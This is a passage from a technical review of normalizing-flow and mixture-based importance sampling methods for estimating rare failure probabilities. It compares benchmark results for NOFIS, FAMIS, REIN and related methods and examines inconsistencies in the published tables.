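The same ambiguity affects error bars, effective sample size and any other statistic computed from the proposal's samples. The original proposal gives B a probability of 10⁻⁵, so 98% of experiments with 2,000 runs never sample B. In those experiments, a system that fails in B gives the same results as one that is safe there. A 95% chance of at least one hit in B would take about 300,000 runs from this proposal. With fewer runs, evidence about B has to come from runs drawn another way or from knowledge of how the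 system works.

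## Benchmark tests of a normalizing flow trained in stages

Researchers already know the failure probability of a benchmark problem, so they can check whether a learned proposal has missed part of it. In the best-known tests of this kind for a single flow, Gao and colleagues (2023) trained the flow in stages and compared it with six older methods on ten problems. These tests remain useful because they include failed variants as well as successful ones, although later methods are more accurate.

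### Training directly on the failures

A flow trained directly on the failure distribution gets no usable training signal at first. Its early samples roughly follow the nominal distribution, so almost all of them are safe and the reverse KL loss is infinite. With a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ and batches of 1,000 samples, only about one batch in a thousand contains a failure.

Gao and colleagues point out that a batch in which every sample failed would not help either. Inside the failure region, q_opt is a rescaled copy of the nominal distribution p, so the loss would look the same as for a flow that is learning p. Training would then pull the samples back towards nominal conditions.

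Gibson, Hoerger and Kroese (2023), in *A Flow-Based Generative Model for Rare-Event Simulation*, kept the direct approach but softened the failure boundary by multiplying p by a penalty factor. The factor equals 1 for a failure and exp(−100d) for a safe run whose score misses the threshold by d. Its logarithm for a safe run is −100d, so the loss is finite everywhere and decreases towards the failures.

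In the simplest test, failure occurs when a standard normal variable exceeds 3, which has a probability of 0.00135. The trained flow was so close to the optimal proposal q_opt that about 380 samples were enough for a 1% error, compared with 7.4 million for plain Monte Carlo. But training took 30,000 batches of 1,000 samples, or 30 million samples, four times what plain Monte Carlo would have needed. In a second test, with two exponential variables, training used a billion samples, and plain Monte Carlo would have reached the same accuracy with about 125 million.

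In the hardest test by Gibson and colleagues, which had between 100 and 1,000 random inputs, a particle takes a random walk and has to pass through one of two slits in a barrier and then reach a screen. The screen is ten standard deviations from the start, so a nominal path essentially never gets there, yet at least 90% of the flow's samples succeeded. Direct training had a great deal of help, because the team replaced the usual noise with two Gaussian clouds, one drifting up and one drifting down, whose average paths already run far past the screen. An engineer looking for unknown failures of a vehicle would not know where to put such clouds.

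### Moving the flow in stages

Gao and colleagues' method, NOFIS (normalizing flow assisted importance sampling), does not need this knowledge because it trains the flow on a series of intermediate targets. Let g(x) be the safety score minus the failure threshold, so that a run fails when g(x) ≤ 0. The user chooses M levels, a₁ > a₂ > … > a_M = 0, and training goes as follows.

1. For level a_m, define the softened target p_m(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(min(τ(a_m − g(x)), 0)). Where g(x) ≤ a_m, this is the nominal density up to a constant. Elsewhere it falls off exponentially, and the constant τ controls how steeply.
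2. Add eight new coupling layers to the end of the flow. They start close to the identity map, so at first the samples stay where the previous stage left them.
3. Draw N noise samples, pass them through all the layers and simulate the resulting conditions.
4. Adjust the new layers to reduce the reverse KL loss. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with fresh samples, for E rounds in total.
5. Freeze these layers and go on to the next level.
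6. After the last level, draw N_IS samples from the complete flow and compute the importance-sampling estimate.

The loss at level m is, up to a constant,

L_m = −(1/N) Σₙ [ Σⱼ log|det Jⱼ| + log p(xₙ) + min(τ(a_m − g(xₙ)), 0) ],

where Jⱼ is the Jacobian of layer j. The first term in the brackets rewards the flow for spreading its samples out. The second favours conditions that are likely in normal use, and the third penalises samples that have not reached the current level. The constant that normalises p_m drops out because it does not depend on the flow.

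A two-dimensional problem called Leaf shows why the stages help. The nominal distribution is a standard Gaussian, and the system fails inside two discs of radius 1 centred at (3.8, 3.8) and (−3.8, −3.8), which gives a failure probability of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶. In their illustration, Gao and colleagues used the levels 26, 15, 8, 3 and 0, which correspond to discs with radii of 5.2, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Numerical integration gives these five regions nominal probabilities of about 0.8, 0.14, 0.012, 0.0004 and 0.000005. When the last stage begins, the flow's samples lie mostly in the discs of radius 2, and about one in 90 is already a failure. A batch of 1,000 therefore contains about 11 failures, whereas nominal sampling would produce about one failure per 200 batches.

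### Results on ten problems

Each training round needs fresh simulations because the flow has changed since the last one. With M levels, E rounds per level, N runs per round and N_IS runs for the final estimate, the total number of runs is M·E·N + N_IS. In the main Leaf test, training took 4 × 20 × 400 = 32,000 runs, and the final estimate used only 20 more (50 according to the appendix). That estimate was typically off by a factor of about 1.3, and plain Monte Carlo would need around two million runs to do as well.

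Gao and colleagues measure accuracy by the absolute difference between the logarithms of the estimate and the reference probability. The base is 10, since they say an error below 1 means the estimate has the right order of magnitude. A plain Monte Carlo result on the Cube problem, which has a reference probability of 2.15 × 10⁻⁹, confirms this. Monte Carlo found no failures in 500,000 runs and had an error of 11.33. The scoring rule treats an estimate of zero as 10⁻²⁰, which is 11.33 powers of ten below the reference.

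The table compares NOFIS with two of the older methods, subset simulation and a Gaussian mixture fitted by the cross-entropy method. Subset simulation dates from 2001 and uses no learned density. It expresses the failure probability as a product of larger conditional probabilities, such as the chance of reaching level a₂ given that a run has reached a₁, and estimates each with random walks. The errors are averages over 20 repetitions, or four for ResNet.

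| Problem | Inputs | Reference probability | NOFIS runs | Gaussian mixture | Subset simulation | NOFIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 2 | 4.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 32,000 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Cube | 6 | 2.15 × 10⁻⁹ | 197,500 | 6.23 | 0.096 | 0.078 |
| Rosenbrock function | 10 | 4.69 × 10⁻⁴ | 7,000 | 15.07 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Levy function | 20 | 3.70 × 10⁻⁶ | 48,200 | 9.20 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Powell function | 40 | 3.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 7,000 | 15.56 | 5.80 | 0.38 |
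| Amplifier circuit | 5 | 1.30 × 10⁻⁵ | 45,000 | 2.89 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Oscillator | 6 | 1.81 × 10⁻⁶ | 31,000 | 2.62 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Charge-pump circuit | 16 | 5.75 × 10⁻⁶ | 35,000 | 12.77 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Optical Y-branch | 26 | 4.27 × 10⁻⁵ | 32,500 | 15.28 | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| ResNet image classifier | 62 | 6.00 × 10⁻⁵ | 18,000 | failed | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The Gaussian mixture had slightly more runs than NOFIS on every problem where it gave a result. In two dimensions, its estimates were typically off by a factor of 1.8, compared with 1.3 for NOFIS. On the six-input Cube problem, it was off by more than six orders of magnitude on average, while NOFIS was within a factor of 1.2. On the 40-input Powell function, NOFIS was off by a factor of 2.4. The mixture's error of 15.56 is about the error an estimate of zero would give, so it evidently found no failures.

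The very large errors reflect how often a method found no failures more than its typical accuracy. In the Rosenbrock problem, plain Monte Carlo should produce about three failures in 7,000 runs, and its average error was 1.87. An estimate of zero has an error of 16.7, so two such estimates among the 20 repetitions would account for nearly all of that average.

Subset simulation was a much stronger baseline. NOFIS had the lower error on nine of the ten problems, but on seven of them the gap was less than 0.1, and the published results include no error bars. Subset simulation was slightly better on the ResNet problem, with an error of 0.55 against 0.61. NOFIS was clearly better only on the Powell function. On most of these problems, replacing subset simulation with a flow would have improved accuracy only a little, though in several cases the flow used 20 to 30% fewer runs.

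### Gaussian mixtures with a larger budget

The Gaussian mixture failed on the Powell function partly because it had too few runs. It had 7,900 in total, and the cross-entropy method splits its runs over several rounds and keeps only a fraction of each. If the mixture's components had full covariance matrices, each matrix had 820 free entries for the 40 inputs, and at most a few hundred samples were available to fit them.

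In 2026, Lorek and colleagues repeated the Leaf, Powell and ResNet problems with much larger budgets, including 100,000 runs for each final estimate. The table shows the coefficient of variation for a plain cross-entropy mixture of six Gaussians, a mixture with a minimum width, and the same mixture after refinement with a flow.

| Problem | Plain cross-entropy mixture | Mixture with minimum width | Refined with a flow |
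|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf | 0.56% | 0.72% | 0.40% |
| Powell | 0.86% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
| ResNet | failed | 0.68% | 0.62% |

With enough runs, the plain mixture solved the Powell problem more precisely than the flow, but it still failed completely on ResNet. The flow improved on the constrained mixture in all three cases, though only slightly on ResNet. Subset simulation also worked on the Powell function this time, with estimates that averaged 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ but varied by about 60%.

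These percentages measure how much repeated estimates vary, but they leave out most of the variation that comes from training. Where Lorek and colleagues describe the repetitions in detail, they trained one proposal and drew 20 sets of samples from it. The averages in the 2023 table therefore can't be compared directly with these percentages, even after converting the units.

The 2026 results also show that a benchmark's known answer can be imprecise. On the Powell function, several methods agreed on about 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, about 8% above the reference probability of 3.15 × 10⁻⁵. Either the reference is slightly too low or the two versions of the problem differ slightly. Gao and colleagues could calculate the reference exactly only for Cube. They estimated the other nine with Monte Carlo runs, typically of 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ samples. An error of 8% hardly affects a comparison between factors of 2.4 and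 10¹⁵, but it matters for methods that aim for errors of 1%.

### How staged training goes wrong

The constant τ has to suit the scale of the safety score. On the Leaf problem with τ = 10, a flow that matched the last softened target perfectly would put about three quarters of its samples in the failure region. With τ = 1, only about 4% would fail, because the target would peak well short of the discs. The estimate would still be correct on average, but 20 final samples would contain no failures more than 40% of the time. A very large τ causes numerical problems. With τ = 1,000, a sample that misses the level by 1 adds 1,000 to the sum in the loss, and a few such samples outweigh the rest of the batch.

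Gao and colleagues varied τ on the amplifier, charge-pump and Y-branch problems and found that the error stayed low between about 10 and 200. Using the best value for each problem cut the error from 0.07 to 0.026, from 0.12 to 0.054 and from 0.11 to 0.023, respectively, which they take as a sign that careful tuning could improve the method. But they found the best values by comparing the estimates with the reference probability, so an engineer who does not know that probability cannot tune τ this way.

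Replacing the reverse KL divergence with the forward one made the results much worse. The program could not sample from p_m, so it reweighted samples from the flow. Each sample x then contributes r log r to the loss, where r = p_m(x)/q(x). If all the samples fall where p_m is almost zero, r and r log r are close to zero for every sample. The estimated loss is then about zero, as it would be for a perfect fit, and training can settle there even though the true divergence is very large.

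The problem is with this particular formula. Helal and Elvira include a forward term in their own loss, but they rescale the weights in each batch to sum to one. Some samples therefore always contribute to the loss, however poor the batch is, so the loss cannot vanish just because the flow has moved away from the target.

Gao and colleagues report that training all the layers at once also did not work properly, whether they used only the loss for the last level or averaged the losses for all the levels, but they give no figures. Using only the last level's loss amounts to the direct approach without hand-placed noise. Leaving the earlier layers unfrozen took more computation and did not consistently reduce the error. Using nine levels instead of the usual four to six did not consistently reduce it either.

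The user also has to set the levels by hand. The rule of thumb is to use about x levels for a probability of 10⁻ˣ and make each region ten times rarer than the one before. To follow it, the user needs a rough idea of the failure probability and of how the safety score is distributed. The formula M·E·N + N_IS does not include any runs spent on getting this information. The cross-entropy method avoids the problem because it sets each threshold from the latest samples. Some error in the levels is harmless, since the flow in the Leaf illustration still learned both discs when the last region was 90 times rarer than the one before. Gao and colleagues call choosing the levels automatically a crucial task for future research.

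Three years later, Helal and Elvira still set the pace of training by hand, lowering a threshold, sharpening the boundary and reducing a temperature on fixed schedules. They warn that training can become unstable if the boundary gets too sharp, or if the temperature reaches its final value too early.

### Gradients that a count of runs leaves out

The NOFIS loss contains g(xₙ), and the sample xₙ depends on the layers being trained, so back-propagation needs the derivative of g with respect to every input. Without these derivatives, the gradient of the loss would contain no information about where the failures are, and the flow would stay close to the nominal distribution.

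Gao and colleagues describe g as a black-box simulation that takes a lot of computation, and count only the number of times they call it. They do not explain where the slopes come from. For the five test functions, the slopes follow from a formula, and for ResNet a standard backward pass supplies them with about as much computation as one or two extra runs. A circuit simulator might not provide them, in which case the obvious substitute is to change each input slightly and rerun the simulation. The charge pump has 16 inputs, so this would take 16 extra runs for each of the 30,000 training samples and raise the total from 35,000 runs to 515,000. Subset simulation needs only the values of g, and it was nearly as accurate with 45,000 runs.

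This matters even more for autonomous systems, because a simulator that runs a car's real software usually provides no slopes, and the score can jump when the software switches from braking to swerving. The slope on one side of such a jump gives no information about the score on the other side.

Later researchers have adopted ways to train a flow or a mixture without these slopes. Lorek and colleagues use an estimator for the reverse KL loss that multiplies the slope of log q by the value of the loss at each sample. It needs only the values of g, but such estimators are often very noisy. Helal and Elvira draw samples and simulate them, then adjust the flow's density at those fixed points. They state that their method works for black-box models.

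### From test functions to autonomous systems

A benchmark with a known failure probability can reveal errors that no statistic from the proposal's own samples would show. If the estimate is consistently half the true value, the flow has probably missed part of the failure region. Benchmarks also allow a fair count of simulation runs, if the count includes training, tuning and gradients.

None of the ten problems involves an autonomous system. The inputs of the circuit problems are small manufacturing variations, such as in a transistor's width and length, which stay fixed during a simulation. The output is a single number, such as the amplifier's gain. In a driving simulation, random inputs arrive at every time step, the car reacts to them, and other drivers react to the car, so a failure may depend on the order of events. The benchmarks also use a standard Gaussian as the nominal distribution,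 so they leave out any error in the model of real conditions.

The ResNet problem is the closest to an autonomous system because it involves a trained neural network. The 62 random inputs scale the network's parameters, and a failure is a loss of accuracy beyond a set limit. But the network only classifies a fixed set of images and does not control anything. The ResNet problem was also the only one on which NOFIS came second. *NOFIS* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the published conference version, presents the method as a tool for analysing rare circuit failures, which fits the evidence better than a claim about vehicles would.

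### Later flow methods

By 2026, estimates made with flows had become much more accurate on the same benchmarks. Helal and Elvira trained a mixture of two flows on the Leaf problem with 35,000 runs, used another 2,000 for the estimate, and had an error of 1.7%. NOFIS had an error of roughly 30% after a similar number of runs. Most of this difference probably comes from the final estimate, for which NOFIS used only 20 samples. If all of its error was sampling noise, 2,000 samples from the same flow would have reduced it to about 3%.

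The methods differed more on problems with more inputs and a more unusual nominal distribution. Helal and Elvira also tested REIN, an earlier flow method, on a funnel-shaped nominal distribution in which one input controls the spread of all the others. REIN was accurate to about 1% with two inputs, but was typically off by a factor of about 4 with 31 inputs and about 400 with 51. The comparison lists no REIN result for 101 inputs. Subset simulation stayed within about 25% on average in all four cases. The mixture of flows stayed within 8%, so not all flows fail on this problem. REIN's large errors with more inputs could not have been predicted from its accuracy with two.

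Several recent methods no longer rely on the flow to find failures. Lorek and colleagues search with a Gaussian mixture and add a flow only as an optional last step, which took about 40 seconds on the ResNet problem. Kruse and colleagues train the flow first and then search for failures in its latent space. *Jeffreys Flow* (2026), which addresses mode collapse in physics, proposes training the flow on samples from parallel tempering, a method that runs random walks at several temperatures and swaps their positions.

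## Benchmark tests with several separate failure regions

A system with several failure regions needs a proposal that samples all of them. In 2026, two research groups tried to build such proposals from mixtures. Helal and Elvira's method, FAMIS (flow-based adaptive multiple importance sampling), sends several Gaussians through one flow. Lorek and colleagues first search for failures with a Gaussian mixture, then fit the mixture, and treat the flow as optional. Comparing the two methods shows how much of the accuracy comes from fitting the shape of a region flexibly and how much comes from covering every region.

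### How FAMIS trains its mixture

FAMIS starts with N Gaussians in the latent space, each with its own mean, covariance and share. All of them pass through the same Real NVP flow, so the proposal is

q(x) = Σₙ αₙ qₙ(x),

where qₙ is the density of the n-th Gaussian after the flow and αₙ is its share. The flow can learn distortions that affect all the regions, while each Gaussian settles on a different one. An extra Gaussian needs more computation but no more simulation runs, because all the components learn from the same samples.

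As before, a run fails when g(x) ≤ 0. One training step goes as follows.

1. Draw 100 conditions and simulate them. Most come from q, but a share ε comes from a broad Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tails reach conditions that q does not yet cover. The share starts at 0.3 to 0.5 and falls to between 0.05 and 0.15.
2. Compute the current target at each condition, p_t(x) ∝ [p(x) / (1 + exp(κ(g(x) − u)))]^(1/T). The offset u starts at 5, which enlarges the failure region, and falls to 0. The sharpness κ rises to between 10 and 25, and the temperature T falls from 20 to 1.
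3. Divide the target by the density that produced the samples, and rescale these weights to sum to one. Each component's new share is the total weight of the samples it accounts for.
4. Adjust the flow and the Gaussians by one gradient step on the loss L = (1 − β)·L_reverse + β·L_forward − 2R, where β falls from about 0.5 to 0.1.

The high starting temperature flattens the target. At T = 20, a standard Gaussian becomes one with a standard deviation of 4.5, so conditions four or five of the original standard deviations from the mean are no longer rare. The forward KL term has more weight early on, while the method searches for failure regions, and the reverse term dominates later, while it refines the fit.

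The last term, R, discourages the components from merging. It sums the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of mismatch, between each component and the whole mixture. Since the components share an invertible flow, R depends only on the Gaussians in the latent space and does not affect the flow. With two equal components, each contributes zero when they coincide and 0.22 when they no longer overlap, and moving them further apart adds nothing. R does not direct components towards undiscovered failures, because two components that split one region between them give the same value of R as two in different regions.

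After 700 steps, the program draws 2,000 samples from the learned mixture, without the Cauchy share, and computes the estimate. The total is 700 × 100 + 2,000 = 72,000 runs. Helal and Elvira recommend at least 1,000 steps for stable training, although they used 700 in their own tests.

### Two components for four regions

Helal and Elvira tested FAMIS on five two-dimensional shapes adapted from those of Gao and colleagues. In the most informative one, a run fails when |x₁x₂| ≥ 10, so each quadrant contains one failure region. The failure probability is 1.08 × 10⁻⁵, split equally among the four regions by symmetry.

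With 50 samples per training step, the relative error was 0.51 with two components and 0.033 with four. With 1,000 samples per step, the errors were 0.381 and 0.014. Adding two components to the two-component version therefore reduced its error far more than using 20 times as many samples per step.

A proposal that missed two of the four regions would have an error near 0.5, because its estimate would be half the true value. The error of 0.381 would also fit this explanation if 58% of the repetitions missed two regions and the rest were nearly exact. This is an inference, since Helal and Elvira do not report which regions each mixture covered. Plain Monte Carlo with the same 702,000 runs would have had an error of 0.36, so the two-component flow was no better.

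The table shows the relative errors on all five shapes with 100 samples per step. The plain Monte Carlo figures are calculated for the same total of 72,000 runs.

| Failure region | Failure probability | Plain Monte Carlo | FAMIS, two components | FAMIS, four components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs (Leaf) | 4.79 × 10⁻⁶ | 170% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Four quadrants | 1.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 113% | 49.1% | 2.1% |
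| Ring | 2.15 × 10⁻³ | 8.0% | 3.9% | 3.2% |
| Four petals | 2.96 × 10⁻³ | 6.8% | 9.0% | 10.3% |
| Four branches | 2.91 × 10⁻² | 2.2% | 6.2% | 5.0% |

FAMIS was far more accurate than plain simulation on the two rarest problems, provided it had enough components. Plain simulation would have done better on the petals and branches problems, because their failures are not rare enough to justify training FAMIS.

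Extra components can also increase the error. On the four branches with 50 samples per step, the error rose from 8.3% with two components to 18.2% with four, probably because there were too few samples to fit each one. Helal and Elvira therefore suggest fewer components when batches are small. They also say the choice is straightforward when the number of failure regions is known, but engineers testing a new system seldom know it. FAMIS can run without this information, but the four-quadrant test shows that its accuracy may depend on it.

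The Cauchy samples probably reached all four regions. If the Cauchy distribution has a scale of 1, about 13% of its draws satisfy |x₁x₂| ≥ 10, so a first batch with a 30% Cauchy share contains about four failures. Two components apparently could not represent all four regions. The final estimate also left out the failures found during training because it used none of the 70,000 training runs.

*Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026) keeps a share of nominal draws and includes every run in the final estimate, using the average of the sampling densities to weight each one. A similar method could have revealed the missing half here. With an average Cauchy share of 20%, FAMIS makes about 14,000 Cauchy draws during training, and those alone would give an estimate with an error of about 15%.

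This would not work with many inputs. In 100 dimensions, a typical draw from the same Cauchy distribution has about six inputs more than ten scale units from the centre. Such a draw is so unlikely under a Gaussian nominal distribution that its importance weight is practically zero.

### Comparison with a single flow in high dimension

The natural comparison for FAMIS is a method with only one flow, such as the one in *REIN*, which trains the flow with a reverse-KL loss on a target that changes step by step. Dasgupta and Johnson (2023) reported in *Learning Importance Sampling Distributions via Normalizing Flows to Estimate Rare-Event Failure Probabilities* that their flow could handle several failure regions and probabilities of about 10⁻⁷.

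Helal and Elvira compared FAMIS with REIN and subset simulation on a problem with 100 to 300 inputs, using two components. The table gives the coefficient of variation over 100 repetitions.

| Inputs | Reference probability | FAMIS | REIN | Subset simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.43 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0% | 12.0% | 23.4% |
| 200 | 3.55 × 10⁻⁷ | 10.3% | 15.5% | 25.0% |
| 300 | 3.71 × 10⁻⁷ | 13.0% | 12.8% | 25.5% |

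On average, all three methods gave estimates within about 5% of the correct value. FAMIS's estimates varied half as much as REIN's with 100 inputs, but this advantage had disappeared by 300 inputs.

This problem has only one failure region, so it does not test coverage. Its safety score is convex because it is a linear function plus even powers of other linear functions, and a convex score gives a failure region in one piece. The problem is also simpler than the number of inputs suggests, because only nine inputs appear in the curved terms and the others matter only through their sum.

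Helal and Elvira did not test REIN on the four-quadrant problem or any other problem with separate failure regions, so their results do not show that a mixture of flows covers such regions better than a single flow.

### The funnel test

The other comparison with REIN is the funnel problem from the previous section. The input v follows a standard normal distribution and controls the spread of the other inputs, which are Gaussian with a standard deviation of exp(v/2). When v is −4, that standard deviation is only 0.14. The only failure region is again a single one, a sphere centred where v = −6 and all the other inputs are zero, so the proposal has to reach the narrow end of the funnel.

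Helal and Elvira conclude that REIN gave stable estimates of the wrong value, but their published figures contradict one another. The table gives probabilities in units of 10⁻⁶, with coefficients of variation in brackets. The logarithmic error is the average absolute difference between the natural logarithms of the estimate and the reference probability.

| Inputs | Reference | FAMIS mean | REIN mean | REIN log error, as printed | REIN log error, from mean and variation |
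|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31.0 | 31.0 (0.5%) | 31.1 (0.9%) | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 31 | 18.7 | 18.7 (4.0%) | 15.2 (1.9%) | 1.362 | 0.21 |
| 51 | 13.7 | 13.6 (7.4%) | 3.03 (3.3%) | 6.054 | 1.51 |

With 51 inputs, REIN's mean estimate was too low by a factor of 4.5, a logarithmic error of 1.51. If 100 estimates have a coefficient of variation of 3.32%, none can differ from their mean by more than about 33%, so every logarithmic error lies between 1.2 and 1.9. The printed average logarithmic error of 6.05 is therefore impossible given that mean and coefficient of variation.

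At least one column must therefore be wrong or follow a different definition. If the logarithmic error is wrong, REIN repeatedly gave an answer 4.5 times too low, which supports Helal and Elvira's explanation. If the coefficient of variation is wrong, the estimates may have varied greatly, with a typical estimate about 400 times too low. The factors of 4 and 400 quoted earlier for 31 and 51 inputs come from the printed logarithmic errors, whereas the means imply factors of only 1.2 and 4.5.

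The mismatches are smaller with 101 inputs. The printed logarithmic error is 0.048 for FAMIS and 0.220 for subset simulation, whereas their means and variation suggest about 0.03 and 0.12.

FAMIS ranks above REIN on either reading. If the printed means are correct, REIN was 19% too low with 31 inputs and 78% too low with 51, while FAMIS was within 2% in every case. FAMIS also used fewer runs, 72,000 compared with REIN's 305,000. The size of REIN's typical error and its cause remain uncertain.

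Subset simulation's average estimate was within 4% of the correct value, but its estimates varied by 11 to 15% and it needed 230,000 to 275,000 runs in the two largest cases. Helal and Elvira also quote results from *A Direct Importance Sampling-based Framework for Rare Event Uncertainty Quantification* (2024). That paper's method had an average estimate within 5% of the correct value and used fewer runs than FAMIS, but its sampler requires the gradient of the safety score.

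### Searching first and fitting afterwards

The search by Lorek and colleagues starts from a Gaussian mixture and draws batches of 25,000 conditions. After each batch, it keeps the 20% closest to failure, refits the mixture to them and blends the result with the previous mixture. It stops when the intermediate threshold reaches the actual failure threshold.

Unlike the cross-entropy method, the search ignores the importance weights when it refits, so a few samples with large weights cannot dominate the fit. This lets the mixture move quickly into the failure region. The resulting mixture has the wrong proportions, and a second stage corrects them by fitting the mixture to weighted samples with a forward or reverse KL loss.

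The minimum component width that guarantees finite variance can stop the search from advancing, because wide components keep producing safe samples. The program therefore relaxes this minimum when progress stalls and restores it before the final fit.

The table shows the published coefficients of variation with 100,000 final samples. All the mixtures from the third column onwards have a minimum width. Where both a forward and a reverse fit are available, the table gives the better one.

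| Problem | Plain cross-entropy mixture | Reverse KL without search | Search only | Search and fit | Search, fit and flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two discs (Leaf), 2 inputs | 0.56% | 1.82% | 0.99% | 0.72% | 0.39% |
| Four branches, 2 inputs | 0.41% | 0.86% | 0.90% | 0.49% | 0.19% |
| Curved boundary, 2 inputs | 0.21% | 0.69% | 0.64% | 0.44% | 0.33% |
| Powell function, 40 inputs | 0.86% | 3.2% | 8.9% | 4.3% | 3.0% |
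| Linear function, 100 inputs | failed | 0.61% | 5.8% | 0.61% | 0.54% |
| ResNet approximation, 62 inputs | failed | 0.89% | 2.4% | 0.68% | 0.62% |
| Lognormal sum, 10 inputs | not reported | 2.1% | 1.4% | 0.68% | 0.62% |

Lorek and colleagues report substantial gains over cross-entropy methods and over variational methods, which minimise the reverse KL divergence. Their approach improves on plain cross-entropy mixtures mainly in reliability. On the first four problems, a plain mixture's estimates varied less than those of the searched and fitted mixture, and on two of these they also varied less than those of the version with a flow. But the plain mixture failed completely on the linear function and the ResNet approximation.

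Their summary table misleadingly lists plain Monte Carlo as the best baseline on the three two-dimensional problems, with the same coefficients of variation as one of the flow versions. For the two discs, that would mean a coefficient of 0.39%, but the true figure for plain Monte Carlo with 100,000 runs is about 144%. The table's figures were probably copied from the wrong row.

The comparison with the safe cross-entropy method of Gao and Karniadakis is also weak evidence. On the 40-input Powell function, a public implementation of that method estimated the failure probability as 9 × 10⁻²⁴ instead of about 3 × 10⁻⁵. This error cannot be due to cross-entropy fitting in general, because a plain cross-entropy mixture solved the same problem.

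### Whether flexibility or coverage matters more

On these problems, the search usually failed without the minimum width, which kept the components wide enough to reach the failures. The flow made a smaller difference, reducing the coefficient of variation by a factor of 1.1 to 2.6, which is equivalent to having 1.2 to 7 times as many final samples.

The search helped most when a forward-KL fit followed it. On the linear function with 100 inputs, Lorek and colleagues also ran a forward-KL method that had the minimum width but no separate search. Its estimates were useless, even though their variance is provably finite here. The 20 estimates ranged from 2 × 10⁻⁹ to 7.8 × 10⁻⁴, while the true value is 2.33 × 10⁻⁴. Their average was 3.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost entirely from the largest estimate.

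The published coefficient of variation for those estimates is 64%, but the estimates varied by about 450%. The lower figure is probably an average of the error bars computed within each run, which don't account for failures that the run did not sample. When the search was run first, the variation fell to 19%, and the average was within 1% of the true value. A reverse-KL fit, however, reached 0.61% with or without the search.

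Several of the problems reveal little about how well a method handles separate failure regions. The linear function fails on one side of a flat boundary. So does this version of the ResNet problem, because Lorek and colleagues replaced the network's change in loss with a linear approximation that is faster to compute. A single shifted Gaussian is already a good proposal for such a region. The flow's small gains there do not show how much it would help with the full network.

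FAMIS was tested on the same two-disc problem, so a rough comparison is possible. With four components, it had an error of 1.0% from 2,000 final samples. With the same number of samples, the constrained mixture would have had an error of about 5%, and the version refined with a flow about 3%. Part of this gap is due to the minimum width, which forces every component to have a standard deviation of at least 0.71, wide for a disc of radius 1. A flexible fit can therefore save many runs once a proposal covers both regions.

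The size of that saving is uncertain because some FAMIS results look too good. Helal and Elvira report an error of 0.2% on the two discs with 1,000 samples per training step. An error that small with 2,000 final samples would require more than 99% of them to be failures, but even a flow that matched the sharpest recommended target exactly would put about 8% of its samples outside the discs. The final sample may have been larger in that test, or the flow may have been narrower than its target.

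The results suggest that a proposal needs to cover the failure regions first, and that flexibility then improves precision. The four-quadrant test is the clearest evidence, because it used the same flow with two components and with four. But neither group gave a Gaussian mixture and a flow the same search results on problems with many known regions, which would settle the question. Helal and Elvira also do not report tests of FAMIS with the repulsion, the Cauchy share or the flow removed, so the contribution of each part is unknown.

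### Sensitivity to settings

Lorek and colleagues varied two settings of their search on the Powell function. The final coefficient of variation stayed between 3.8% and 4.3% when they changed the share of samples kept in each round from 5% to 50%, and between 3.9% and 4.8% when they changed how strongly each new fit replaces the old one. The reverse-KL fit was much more sensitive to how smoothly the target crosses the failure boundary. It worked well only within a narrow range of smoothing, so the program sets the smoothing automatically from the variation in the safety score.

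The effect of the number of components is harder to judge. The published results for 6 and 16 components are identical to three digits for most methods on six of the seven problems, which suggests that one set was copied from the other. Only the lognormal sum gives a usable comparison. On that problem, reducing the number of components from 16 to 6 raised the coefficient of variation from 0.68% to 0.73% after a forward fit, and from 2.0% to 3.9% after a reverse fit.

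FAMIS has more schedules to set, and Helal and Elvira give advice on setting them but no measurements of how changing them affects the results. They recommend lowering the temperature over the first 85 to 90% of training. They warn that too small a starting offset makes the first target hard to reach, and too large a one wastes runs on irrelevant conditions. Their starting offset of 5 is in the units of the safety score, so it cannot be applied directly to a car whose score is in seconds.

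### Regions that a search does not find

Lorek and colleagues tested their search on a two-dimensional score with three peaks, arranged so that the slopes near the nominal conditions lead towards only two of them. Of 1,000 gradient searches started from nominal conditions, 499 ended at one peak, 501 at another and none at the third. Their own search placed components on all three peaks, whether it had 6, 16 or 18 components.

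This shows that drawing a spread of samples can find a peak that following the slope misses. But the missed peak was nearly three times as high as the others, so any sample that landed near it ranked among the best and pulled the mixture toward it. A low, narrow peak would be harder to find.

In *Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation*, Kinnear and DiazDelaO (2026) warn that methods which locate failures and fit a proposal at the same time can drift away from important regions, much as an optimiser gets stuck at a local peak. They borrow a technique from evolutionary algorithms that keeps separate groups of samples around different peaks. They fit a simple mixture only after this search has populated the failure regions, and then correct the components' weights. In their tests on several problems with multiple failure regions, the method, which does not use a flow,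 consistently avoided the breakdowns they observed in existing methods.

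## Simulator experiments with neural bridge sampling

The methods described so far draw their final samples from the learned density. In *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020) instead used Markov chains to move a population of simulated conditions towards failure, with a flow to make those moves easier and the final calculation more precise. They also tested the method on closed-loop simulators, in which a controller reacts to its surroundings throughout each run.

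### A ladder of intermediate targets

As before, f(x) is the safety score and a run fails when f(x) ≤ γ. The method uses a series of intermediate targets with densities proportional to

ρ_k(x) = p(x) · exp(β_k [γ − f(x)]_-),

where [z]_- equals z if z is negative and zero otherwise. NOFIS later used the same kind of penalty, but it moves the threshold and keeps the steepness fixed, whereas here the threshold stays at γ and the steepness β_k increases. With β_0 = 0 the target is the nominal distribution, and as β_k grows it approaches q_opt.

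Let Z_k be the integral of ρ_k, so that Z_0 = 1. The failure probability is then a product of much larger numbers:

P_F = (Z_1/Z_0) × (Z_2/Z_1) × … × (Z_K/Z_(K−1)) × (share of the last target's samples that fail).

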